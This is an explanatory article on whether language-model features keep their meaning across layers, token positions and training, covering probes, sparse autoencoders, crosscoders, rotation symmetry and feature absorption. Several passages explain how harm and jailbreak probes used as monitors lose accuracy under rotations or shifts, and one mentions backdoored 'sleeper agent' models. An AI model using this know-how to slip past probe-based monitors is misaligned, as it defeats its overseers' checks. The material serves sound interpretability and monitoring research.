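# Do a language model's internal representations keep the same meaning across layers, token positions and training?

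## Activations, features and the tools that read them

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues. To make a prediction, it computes many intermediate numbers, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. For many concepts, such as "this request is harmful" or "this statement is true", they have found a direction among the numbers that tracks the concept. They use these directions to study models, alter their behaviour and watch for misuse. But each direction is found at one stage of the computation, at one place in the text and in one saved version of the model, and it may not represent the same concept elsewhere.

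### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A fixed procedure first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector it computes for one token at one layer is called an activation. Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each activation contains 4,096 numbers.

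Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens, so that the vector for "it" can pick up something from the noun it refers to. The other part, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each token's vector separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on. If $h_\ell$ is the activation after layer $\ell$, the rule, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it, is

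$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell), \qquad h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}).$$

(This leaves out a normalisation step that rescales the vectors.) The activation after layer 17 is therefore the token's starting vector plus 34 additions, 17 from attention and 17 from MLPs. Every layer reads from this running sum, called the residual stream, and adds its output to it. The idea goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021).

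The additive rule gives some reason to expect stability, because whatever layer 5 writes is still in the sum at layer 20 unless a layer in between cancels it. But by layer 20, 15 more layers have added to the sum, and nothing in the architecture stops them from cancelling, rewriting or outweighing what layer 5 wrote.

The individual entries of the vector mean little. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a thought experiment about word embeddings, the vectors a model assigns to words. If you apply any invertible linear transformation to the embeddings and undo it in the next weights, the model produces the same outputs, but its embeddings have completely different entries. The same reasoning applies at least roughly to the residual stream, so researchers look for meaningful directions in it rather than single entries.

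### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input, or of the computation, that the model represents. According to the linear representation hypothesis, models represent features as directions in activation space. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates this with a mountain: an input can lie far along the directions for "tallness", "pyramid", "peak" and perhaps even "Matterhorn", all at once. In symbols,

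$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i,$$

where $\phi_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is how strongly the feature is present. The projection $\phi_i \cdot h$ gives an approximate measure of that strength.

The linear representation hypothesis is false if it means that all features are directions. Several models represent the days of the week around a circle, which takes two dimensions, and Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) list spirals and other shapes in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. The weaker claim that some features are directions has plenty of support, but it is nearly unfalsifiable because finding a feature that isn't a direction doesn't contradict it. Lee and colleagues therefore want every such claim tied to a particular model, a location inside it, a feature and a dataset.

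Whether a linear classifier finds a feature in a model's activations can depend on how researchers define the feature. In a small model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear classifiers identified whether a square held a black or a white stone with 62–75% accuracy, which suggested that the model did not represent the board linearly. When researchers changed the labels to "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99%, showing that the model did encode the board linearly. Similarly, a feature that seems to have disappeared between two layers or two model versions may only need a different label.

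A space of 4,096 dimensions has at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, but a model that writes code and discusses medieval law presumably represents many more features than that. The superposition hypothesis is that models represent more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are only almost perpendicular. This causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, others look slightly active too. Interference does little harm if each feature is rare, because two overlapping features then seldom occur together. Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in a tiny network with five features and only two dimensions to represent them. The network represented only the two most important features when all five were active most of the time, but it represented more than two, with some overlap, when they were rare.

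Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Its best-known sign is a neuron that responds to several unrelated things, but Barez and colleagues point out that such neurons can arise even when there are no more features than neurons. If the hypothesis holds, a projection onto one feature's direction always picks up a little of the neighbouring features, so how cleanly it measures that feature depends on which others are active in the text.

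### Linear probes, AUC and steering

The simplest tool for reading a feature is a linear probe. A researcher collects labelled examples, say harmful and harmless requests, records the activation $x$ at a chosen layer for each, and fits a linear classifier with the score

$$s(x) = w \cdot x + b.$$

Here $w$ is a vector of weights and $b$ is a fixed offset. A high score means "harmful". *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) observes that the score depends only on the part of $x$ that lies along $w$. Activations can move any distance at right angles to $w$ without changing the score, while a modest shift along $w$ can push every harmless request over the threshold. The size of a change in the activations is therefore a poor guide to its effect on a probe.

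There are several ways to choose $w$. Logistic regression, the method Tsatsos uses, adjusts the weights until the scores predict the labels as well as possible. A cruder method needs no optimisation at all: average the activations of the harmful examples, average those of the harmless ones, and subtract. Scaled to length one, the result is the difference-of-means direction,

$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}} \rVert}.$$

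It works well. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, computed it from 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts in 12 small models, and it separated the two kinds of prompt with an average AUC of 0.975.

AUC, the usual measure of a probe's performance, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose three harmful requests score 2.1, 0.8 and −0.3, and two harmless ones score 0.5 and −1.2. The harmful request scores higher in five of the six harmful–harmless pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect probe gets 1.

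AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Adding 10 to every score leaves it unchanged, although every harmless request may then be above the alarm threshold. A detector with a high AUC can also miss many harmful prompts when false alarms must be kept rare. Llorente-Saguer compared the difference-of-means direction with one optimised for AUC and found nearly the same average AUC, 0.975 against 0.982. With the threshold set to allow false alarms on 1% of benign prompts, the difference-of-means direction caught 71% of the harmful prompts and the optimised one caught 80%. A publicly available safety classifier with an AUC of 0.94 caught only 30% at that setting.

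A probe may also measure something other than the property its labels describe. Harmful requests tend to contain alarming words, so a probe can score well by detecting those words. Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest, a prompt collection that guards against this by pairing questions like "How can I kill a person?" with "How can I kill a Python process?". Even so, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign but harmful-sounding prompts in another collection, which suggests that they partly detect the appearance of harm.

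Even a probe with an AUC of 1 shows only that a linear classifier can extract the information, not that the model uses it. To test whether the model does, researchers intervene, for example by steering. They add a multiple of a direction to the residual stream while the model runs and see how the output changes. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) describes this technique for concepts in general. In a famous example, researchers amplified a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model's answers shifted towards the topic of the bridge.

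### Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders

A probe can find only the concept that somebody thought to label. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, needs no labels. It is a small separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used this form:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)_i, \qquad \hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i.$$

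The first equation is the encoder, which computes how strongly, if at all, entry $i$ of the dictionary, called a latent, fires on the activation $x$. ReLU sets negative values to zero, so a latent is either zero or positive. The second equation is the decoder, which rebuilds the activation. Whenever latent $i$ fires, it adds a multiple of its direction $d_i$, which is one column of the decoder matrix. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt activation and the total amount of firing, and the second penalty keeps most latents at zero most of the time. Some later versions, including the one in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2024), instead keep the $k$ strongest latents and set the rest to zero.

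Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on 8 billion activations from the MLP of a one-layer model. In the run they studied most closely, the SAE represented the activations of 512 neurons with 4,096 latents. A person could interpret many of these latents by reading the texts on which they fired.

A latent's encoder determines its firing pattern, the set of inputs on which it is active, and its decoder column determines the direction it writes. A latent at layer 5 and another at layer 15 could fire on exactly the same texts but write in quite different directions. It would then be defensible to call them the same feature based on their firing patterns, or different features based on their decoder directions.

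An ordinary SAE is trained on one layer of one version of a model, so comparing two layers means training two SAEs and matching their latents. This matching is difficult. Barez and colleagues report that two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half their features. A larger dictionary also tends to replace one broad latent with several narrower ones, which is known as feature splitting.

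A crosscoder avoids the matching by training on everything together. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. It takes the activations $a^\ell(x)$ that one input $x$ produces at several layers, computes a single set of firing strengths from all of them, and then rebuilds each layer with that layer's own decoder:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_\ell W^\ell_{\text{enc}}\, a^\ell(x) + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{a}^\ell(x) = W^\ell_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b^\ell_{\text{dec}}.$$

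Each latent has one firing pattern and a separate direction for every layer. The training penalty shrinks a latent's decoder column at any layer where the latent does not help reconstruct the activations, so the column's length shows roughly how strongly the feature is present there.

These equations also apply to activations from different models instead of different layers. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder Paper* explains that one can compare a base model with its chat version by joining their two activations for the same prompt into a single vector twice as long, then training what is essentially an SAE on it. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) compares 32 stages of one model's training in the same way.

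A crosscoder treats a feature as the same if it fires on the same inputs, even if its direction changes. A single latent can't represent a feature whose direction stays the same while the inputs that trigger it change, so the crosscoder would have to spread that feature over several latents or leave part of it out of the reconstruction.

### One probe, three changes

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training sets. Pretraining is the first and longest stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a large body of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, for instance to turn the pretrained model into a chat assistant. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment. Developers rarely publish more than a few, but Pythia, a family of open models built for research, includes 154 checkpoints for each model,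 from step 0 to step 143,000 of pretraining.

Suppose an engineer wants to catch harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. She collects examples, records the layer 17 activation on the last token of each prompt, and fits a probe. Layer 17 is a realistic choice, since Tsatsos also settled on it for this model, though with activations averaged over the last eight tokens. Probes are also used outside research. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes some that score a model's answer token by token as the model produces it.

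The engineer might then use her probe in three new settings. She might apply it at another layer, say 25, because a colleague's tools already record activations there. She might use it at a different position or in a different context, such as on tokens in the middle of a reply or on the fortieth turn of a long conversation, though all her examples were single questions. Or she might use it on a new version of the model, after the developer fine-tunes the original and releases a successor. In all three cases the activation still has 4,096 entries, so $w \cdot x + b$ still returns a score, even if that score is no longer related to harm.

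## What it means for a representation to keep its meaning

The engineer's probe will return a score in any new setting. Whether the score still tracks harm depends on what has stayed the same about the representation, and "the same feature" can mean at least four things:

1. The direction is the same. If $d$ and $d'$ are the unit vectors for the feature in the old and new settings, their cosine similarity $d \cdot d'$ (the cosine of the angle between them) is close to 1.
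2. The firing pattern is the same. The feature is active on the same inputs, and about as strongly.
3. The effect on later computation is the same. Adding or removing the feature changes the model's output in the same way.
4. The information is still decodable. A new probe, trained from scratch in the new setting, predicts the label as well as the old one did.

Different tools test different criteria. A crosscoder groups features by firing pattern, steering tests their effect, and a retrained probe tests whether the information can be decoded. A frozen probe works only if the direction stays roughly where it was and the scores stay on the correct sides of the old threshold.

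### Causes and uses

Philosophers have long disagreed about what gives a mental state its content, and two of their main answers resemble the criteria of firing pattern and later effect. Causal theories, surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, try to explain how thoughts can be about things in terms of what causes the thoughts. Their defenders disagree on the exact relation; according to the entry's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content*, Stampe proposed a causal relation between individuals, Fodor a lawlike connection between properties, and Dretske an informational one.

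Some definitions of representation are very strict. Charles Wallis's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives Dretske's 1981 definition, on which a state represents a property if and only if the property has probability 1 given the state. Cummins's 1989 version requires the system to produce the state when, only when, and because the property is present. Taken literally, these definitions leave no room for error, because if a horse on a dark night sometimes triggers your "cow" thought, then that thought never meant "cow".

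The rival view is conceptual role semantics. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics*, an item's meaning depends on how people use it, not on what it is made of. *Inferentialism, Australian-Style* gives the example of a mental symbol AND, which stands for conjunction if accepting P and accepting Q together lead a thinker to accept P AND Q, and accepting P AND Q leads the thinker to accept each part. Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, also counts the effects a thought would have in circumstances that may never arise. His version includes a representation's role in perception as well, so it takes causes into account.

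Using a harm probe assumes something like the causal view, since the probe is useful only if harmful requests cause high scores. Steering experiments measure something closer to Block's counterfactual effects. Under both theories, the direction itself is irrelevant to what a representation means, because it is more like the shape of a written word than its meaning.

### Cases that pull the criteria apart

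The table lists four possible changes to a model and which criteria would still hold after each one. The last column is about a linear probe.

| Change | Direction | Firing pattern | Later effect | Decodable after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later layers stop reading the direction | same | same | different | yes |
| The refusal direction also fires on medical questions | same | different | same | yes |
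| The model stores a property only as a combination of two others | different | different | same | no |
| The whole residual stream rotates, and the weights compensate | different | same | same | yes |

Suppose someone edits Llama-3.1-8B so that no layer after 17 responds to the harm direction. For any given prompt, the layer 17 activations are unchanged, because they depend only on the layers up to 17. The engineer's probe works as well as before, but the information it picks up no longer influences the output. Fine-tuning might have a milder effect of this kind, leaving a representation in place but changing how later layers use it.

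The refusal case is the reverse. Suppose a direction makes a chat model refuse, and fine-tuning teaches the model to refuse medical questions as well as harmful requests. Activity along the direction still causes refusal but is no longer a good sign of a harmful request. A retrained probe can still detect harmful requests if other directions distinguish them from medical questions. Tsatsos cites a similar finding in real models by Galichin and colleagues (2026), in which features from base models remained relevant in the chat versions but fired in different patterns.

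The decodability criterion can fail when a property is a combination of two others, because a linear probe may not detect it. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, embedded two quantities $a$ and $b$, each either −1 or +1, in 64 dimensions and trained probes to predict whether they were equal. The four possible inputs form a square with the "equal" cases at opposite corners, so no straight boundary separates them from the "unequal" ones. A linear probe got 50.1% balanced accuracy, which is chance. A quadratic probe, which can multiply $a$ by $b$, got 100%. A later MLP could do the same multiplication, so the model might use the property even though every linear probe fails. Subject–verb agreement has this structure, since it depends on whether two words match in number. In Pythia-410M, Lee and Kondor trained linear probes on the subject and the verb, then predicted agreement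 from the probes' scores. A linear combination of the scores reached an AUC of 0.755, and one that multiplied them reached 0.955. A failed linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a model has lost the information.

### Rotating the whole residual stream

Multiplying vectors by an orthogonal matrix $Q$ (one for which $Q^\top Q = I$) rotates them, possibly with a reflection, and preserves all lengths and angles. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved that you can rotate a transformer's residual stream by any such matrix, adjust the weights to match, and get a model with exactly the same outputs. They wanted to shrink models by rotating the residual stream into coordinates where some entries matter little and deleting those entries. But the theorem also gives an argument against identifying a feature with its direction.

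To see how it works, write each attention or MLP block as $W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,\mathrm{norm}(h))$. The matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ reads from the residual stream, $\sigma$ stands for the block's nonlinear computation, and $W_{\text{out}}$ writes the result back. The normalisation step divides $h$ by its length. Let $E$ be the matrix that supplies each token's starting vector and $U$ the one that turns the last activation into scores for the next token. Now replace

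$$E \to QE, \qquad W_{\text{in}} \to W_{\text{in}}Q^\top, \qquad W_{\text{out}} \to QW_{\text{out}}, \qquad U \to UQ^\top.$$

A token that used to start as $h$ now starts as $Qh$. Rotation doesn't change its length, so $\mathrm{norm}(Qh) = Q\,\mathrm{norm}(h)$, and the first block computes

$$QW_{\text{out}}\,\sigma\big(W_{\text{in}}Q^\top Q\,\mathrm{norm}(h)\big) = Q\,W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma\big(W_{\text{in}}\,\mathrm{norm}(h)\big).$$

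This is the old update, rotated. Adding it to $Qh$ gives the old sum, rotated, and the same holds for every later block. Any constant vector that a block adds to the stream must be rotated too. At the end, $UQ^\top Qh = Uh$, so the model gives each possible next token the same score as before.

A feature with direction $\phi$ now has direction $Q\phi$. Since $(Q\phi)\cdot(Qh) = \phi\cdot h$, it is active on the same inputs and to the same degree, and later layers respond to it as before. But the engineer's frozen probe now computes $w \cdot Qh$. In 4,096 dimensions, a random rotation leaves a vector almost perpendicular to its original direction, with a typical cosine of about 1/64, so her probe would score close to chance even though the model behaves identically.

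Representations therefore don't need to share a direction to share a meaning, at least if meaning depends at all on what causes a representation or how the model uses it. The refusal example shows that sharing a direction isn't sufficient either.

### Normalisation layers and the privileged basis

The argument works only if the normalisation step commutes with rotation, meaning that their order doesn't matter. RMSNorm, which Llama models use, divides by the vector's length and then applies a learned scale to each coordinate. The division commutes with rotation, and the next weight matrix can absorb the scales. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the entries. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this singles out the direction in which all entries are equal. *KroQuant* (2026) tested both methods on random 64-dimensional vectors.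 Rotating, normalising and rotating back changed the unscaled RMSNorm result by at most 0.0000017, which is rounding error, and the LayerNorm result by up to 0.92.

LayerNorm is a minor obstacle to rotating a transformer's representations. Ashkboos and colleagues show how to move the mean subtraction into the preceding weight matrices and the scales into the following ones. This produces an equivalent RMSNorm transformer whose representations can be rotated without changing the model's output. Normalisation does limit the exact symmetry to rotations and reflections, because other invertible transformations stretch the space and change the lengths of vectors.

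The coordinates of trained models don't look arbitrary. In large transformers, a few coordinates hold values up to 20 times larger than any other, whereas features pointing in random directions would each spread thinly over all the coordinates. Researchers call a set of coordinates that stands out in this way a privileged basis. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found 20 to 60 outlier coordinates of this kind out of 1,280 in a typical layer of a model with 200 million parameters. They also measured kurtosis, which describes how heavy the tails of a distribution are. Random directions should give a kurtosis of about 3, the value for a normal distribution. The real activations gave far higher values, and randomly rotating them lowered the kurtosis to almost exactly 3.

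Experiments suggest that the model does not need its privileged basis. Elhage and colleagues rotated a trained model that used a version of RMSNorm, and its loss (average prediction error) changed by less than it does between training runs with different random seeds. They also trained new models with fixed random rotations at every point where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. These models learned just as well, even when every read and write had its own rotation. The kurtosis of their residual streams was about 3.

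Elhage and colleagues provisionally attributed the privileged basis to Adam, the usual algorithm for updating a language model's weights, which rescales the update to each weight using that weight's past gradients. The LessWrong post *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* supports this explanation with a 12-million-parameter model that had no privileged basis when trained with plain stochastic gradient descent. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, traces the problem to Adam's squaring of each entry of the gradient, because squaring the entries before a rotation gives a different result from squaring them afterwards. Singh trained pairs of transformers that initially computed the same function and differed only by a rotation inside their attention heads. The two models in each pair stayed indistinguishable under ordinary gradient descent, but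 under Adam they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the matrices that determine their attention scores differed by 56%.

The privileged basis doesn't show that a representation's direction determines its meaning. Singh notes that reordering coordinates or flipping their signs makes no difference to Adam. If the same holds for the residual stream, as the element-by-element arithmetic suggests, the outliers that appear in coordinate 7 in one training run could equally well appear in coordinate 900 in another.

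### What holds the coordinates in place

In practice, developers don't release copies of Llama with randomly rotated internal coordinates, and probes trained in one setting often work in another without retraining. Something must keep the coordinates stable, and what does so differs between layers, token positions and model versions.

The skip connection keeps the coordinates the same between layers because it carries the running sum past each block unchanged. Ashkboos and colleagues wanted a different rotation $Q_\ell$ at each block and found that they couldn't do this by changing the weights alone. They had to insert an extra matrix, $Q_{\ell-1}^\top Q_\ell$, into the skip connection to convert the sum from one block's coordinates to the next's. An ordinary transformer has no such matrix, so all its layers share one set of coordinates, though they may use them differently. Ashkboos and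 colleagues wanted separate rotations because the directions of greatest variation differed from block to block.

Shared weights tie together the meanings of representations at different token positions, because a layer's MLP uses the same matrices for every token. If token 50 used rotated coordinates and token 5 didn't, the same $W_{\text{in}}$ would pick up different features from each. This constraint covers only the general processing within a layer. A model can still learn to use a direction differently depending on what attention has brought in from earlier text, and researchers have found directions for factuality that flip during a conversation.

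No part of the architecture connects one model version to another. Two models trained from different random starting weights can end up in unrelated coordinates, since training works equally well in any of them. A fine-tuned model keeps its parent's coordinates because it starts from its parent's weights and training puts little pressure on it to change coordinates. The loss is the same for every rotated copy of the model, so its gradient never points towards one. Adam rescales its updates, so they aren't guaranteed to share this property. Tsatsos describes a result that fits this account, from MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), who built "sleeper agents", models that misbehave when a trigger appears, and found directions that detected the trigger. These directions generalised well between sleeper agents with the same base model and different hidden goals, but didn't carry over to other base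 models.

For models with no common ancestor, the most promising approach is to learn a translation between their activations. Lee and Kondor prove that a translation exists in an idealised case. Suppose two models have final activations $h$ and $h'$ of the same size and always produce identical output scores, so that $U'h' = Uh$ on every input. If the output matrices have full rank and the activations span the whole space, solving for $h'$ shows that it differs from $h$ only by an invertible linear map. If the output layers include constant offsets, the activations may also differ by a shift. The theorem covers only the last layer, and two models could compute the same outputs in very different ways in their middle layers.

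Lee and Kondor also formally define when two models share concepts. Each model has a collection of linear probes, treated as functions from inputs to scores, and the models share concepts if the two collections can express the same set of functions. Lee and Kondor prove that the activation spaces of two such models are the same space in different coordinates, once we discard from each space every direction that all of that model's probes ignore. This makes the decodability criterion precise and shows that two models can share concepts without their full activations matching.

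They tested the idea by training 11 probes on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and moving them to Mistral-7B, a model from a different developer. To translate the probes, they ran the same unlabelled prompts through both models and fitted a linear map. On Mistral, the translated probes reached an AUC of 0.97 for sentiment and 0.93 for toxicity, but only 0.67 for jailbreak attempts. On a randomly initialised model, the AUCs for the five concepts tested were between 0.51 and 0.63. So unrelated models share some concepts in this sense, but the translated jailbreak probe is too weak to use as a monitor.

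### How much a frozen probe loses

A calculation shows how the two main kinds of change affect a frozen probe. Suppose the average harmful request and the average harmless request lie 3 units apart, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1 in every direction. The probe measures position along the line between the averages, with zero at the midpoint, so harmful requests score +1.5 on average and harmless ones −1.5. The alarm threshold is 0. The difference between a random harmful score and a random harmless one then has mean 3 and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$. The AUC is the probability that this difference is positive, which is $\Phi(3/\sqrt{2}) = 0.983$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$.

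If the line joining the class means rotates by an angle $\theta$ about its midpoint, the means stay 3 apart in activation space, but their separation along the old probe shrinks to $3\cos\theta$. If both classes instead shift by 1.5 in the direction opposite to the probe, their separation along it stays at 3, but harmful requests now score 0 on average and harmless ones −3.

| Change | Separation along the probe | AUC | Harmful requests caught | False alarms |
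|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 0.983 | 93% | 7% |
| 30° rotation | 2.6 | 0.967 | 90% | 10% |
| 90° rotation | 0 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 180° rotation | −3.0 | 0.017 | 7% | 93% |
| Shift of 1.5 against the probe | 3.0 | 0.983 | 50% | 0.1% |

A 30° rotation does little damage, because the cosine of a small angle is close to 1. It is also realistic, since Tsatsos measured rotations of 17° to 35° between base models and their fine-tuned successors. Real noise varies by direction, so the loss from a rotation can be larger or smaller than the cosine implies. The shift is more dangerous, because the probe misses half of the harmful requests while the order of the scores, and so the AUC, stays the same. Retraining the probe after any of these changes would bring it back to 0.983.

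Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, prove a general version of the rotation result. In their example, a probe learns to tell squares from circles using only red shapes, and then has to classify blue ones. Let $u_{\text{red}}$ be the average activation for red squares minus the average for red circles, let $u_{\text{blue}}$ be the same for blue, and let $\alpha$ be the cosine similarity between them. The probe is $u_{\text{red}}$ scaled to length one. Measured from the midpoint between the blue classes, the blue averages lie at $\pm u_{\text{blue}}/2$, and projecting them onto the probe gives $\pm\lVert u_{\text{blue}}\rVert\alpha/2$. If the blue scores are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$ within each class, the error rate is

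$$P_{\text{error}} = \Phi\left(-\frac{\lVert u_{\text{blue}}\rVert}{2\sigma}\,\alpha\right).$$

With a separation of 3, unit noise and a 30° rotation, this gives $\Phi(-1.30)$, or 10%, as in the table. At $\alpha = 0$ the probe is at chance, and when $\alpha$ is negative it does worse. For example, at $\alpha = -0.5$, with the same separation and noise, it gets 77% of cases wrong. At $\alpha = -1$ the two contexts use the same line in opposite directions, so a probe trained in one context gives high scores to the wrong class in the other. A researcher who ignored the sign of $\alpha$ would report a perfect match.

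The derivation also works if the two contexts are layers, positions in a conversation or versions of a model instead of colours, as long as the activations have the same number of entries. But the formula measures blue scores from the blue midpoint, which assumes someone has already corrected for any shift, so it covers the rotations in the table but not the shift.

Alignment can also change as a network learns. Yang and colleagues solved the training of a small linear network exactly and found that, under common conditions, $\alpha$ rises above its final value and then falls back. They also proved that, in very wide two-layer networks, two standard kinds of nonlinearity never strengthen alignment and usually weaken it. This led them to experiment on Gemma 4 E2B, an open language model from Google, by removing the nonlinearity from the MLP just before the activations they were reading. Alignment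 rose for all 18 concepts they tested, which were defined by pairs of words in two languages, such as "man" and "hombre". For 17 of them the probes generalised at least as well as before, with an average gain in accuracy of about one percentage point.

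## How feature splitting changes what is being compared

The engineer's probe comes with labelled examples, so the engineer knows which property to look for in a new setting. Researchers who want to know what happens to a model's features in general usually compare SAE latents instead, so most of the evidence about layers and checkpoints is evidence about latents. An SAE's latents depend on the model, the size of the dictionary, how strongly training penalises firing, and the SAE's random starting weights. Two SAEs can therefore learn different latents even when the model hasn't changed.

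### One latent becomes several

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of different sizes on the same one-layer model and found that a single latent in a small dictionary could correspond to several in a larger one, which they called feature splitting. One example was base64, a scheme for writing binary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. In the dictionary with 512 latents, one latent fired on all base64 text. With 4,096 latents, three covered the same text between them. One tended to fire on letters and another on digits. The third fired on strings that decode into readable text, though the researchers did not see this pattern at first. With 16,384 latents, many more fired on base64.

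The narrower latents can track distinctions that affect the model's predictions. For example, tokenization merges neighbouring digits into one token, so another digit rarely follows a token made of digits, and the digit latent gives digits less support as the next token. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an idealised set of "true features", which smaller dictionaries summarise. But as their dictionaries grew, some latents split and others merged, so the larger dictionaries didn't simply subdivide the smaller ones.

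### Latents that miss cases they should catch

Splitting does little harm if the pieces are easy to find. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports that one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, had separate latents for tokens beginning with "L" and with "l". A "starts with L" detector can combine both. The paper also reports a more troublesome kind of splitting, feature absorption, in which a general latent stops firing on cases where a more specific latent fires instead.

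Their experiments used spelling because the right answer is always known. They gave the model prompts such as "dog has the first letter:", recorded its activations on the word, trained a linear probe for each letter and looked for the SAE latent closest to each probe. In an SAE with about 16,000 latents at layer 3, one latent looked like a detector for words starting with S, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall and is at most 1) of 0.81. But it did not activate on "short", which the model could spell and the probe classified correctly; a latent for that particular word activated instead.

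The "short" latent's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly as the main latent, so it added roughly as much of the S direction to the residual stream. Switching it off changed the model's preference for the letter S far more than switching off any other latent did. After Chanin and colleagues removed the S component from the latent's direction, switching the latent off no longer had a significant effect. The model still represented the first letter of "short", but the information had moved to a latent that nobody would have labelled "starts with S".

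Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where none of the main latents activate and one other latent clearly dominates. They also can't measure absorption past layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers, because by then attention has copied the letter information to the end of the prompt. If a latent stops activating on "short" at layer 20, the cause could therefore be absorption or a real change in where the model keeps the information.

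### Why sparsity rewards both

The penalty on firing is enough to cause absorption. Let $a$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $b$ the direction for "short", both of length one and perpendicular to each other. Other S words produce the activation $a$, and "short" produces $a+b$. Chanin and colleagues considered a family of two-latent dictionaries, with a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 that sets the amount of absorption:

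| Latent | Encoder | Decoder |
|---|---|---|
| "starts with S" | $a-\delta b$ | $a$ |
| "short" | $b$ | $b+\delta a$ |

On an ordinary S word, the general latent fires with strength 1 and the specific one stays at zero, which rebuilds $a$ exactly. On "short", the general latent fires with strength $1-\delta$ and the specific one with strength 1. The reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta)\,a + (b+\delta a) = a+b,$$

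so it is perfect whatever $\delta$ is. The amount of firing does depend on $\delta$. If $p_{10}$ is the probability of an S word other than "short" and $p_{11}$ the probability of "short", the average total is

$$p_{10} + p_{11}(2-\delta).$$

This falls as $\delta$ rises, so the penalty favours full absorption, where the general latent never fires on "short". In Chanin and colleagues' toy data, the general feature was present in 25% of inputs and the specific one in 5%, always together with the general one. The formula gives an average of 0.30 without absorption and 0.25 with it. Most SAEs fix the decoder columns at length one, which the proof doesn't assume. The absorbing latent then has to fire with strength $\sqrt{2}$, which makes the average 0.27, still below 0.30. An SAE trained on the toy data learned the absorbed solution. When all the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered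 them perfectly.

Larger dictionaries can also reduce total firing by combining unrelated features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents needs two of them for a blue square, "blue" and "square", while a dictionary with nine can have a latent for every combination and needs only one. If the directions are perpendicular and of length one, total firing drops from 2 to $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, even though the "blue square" latent adds no new information. A "base64 digit" latent similarly reduces total firing compared with separate latents for "base64" and "digit".

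TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of latents active per token, have no such penalty. Absorption still helps them by freeing a place for another latent. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in these SAEs too.

### Is any dictionary the right one?

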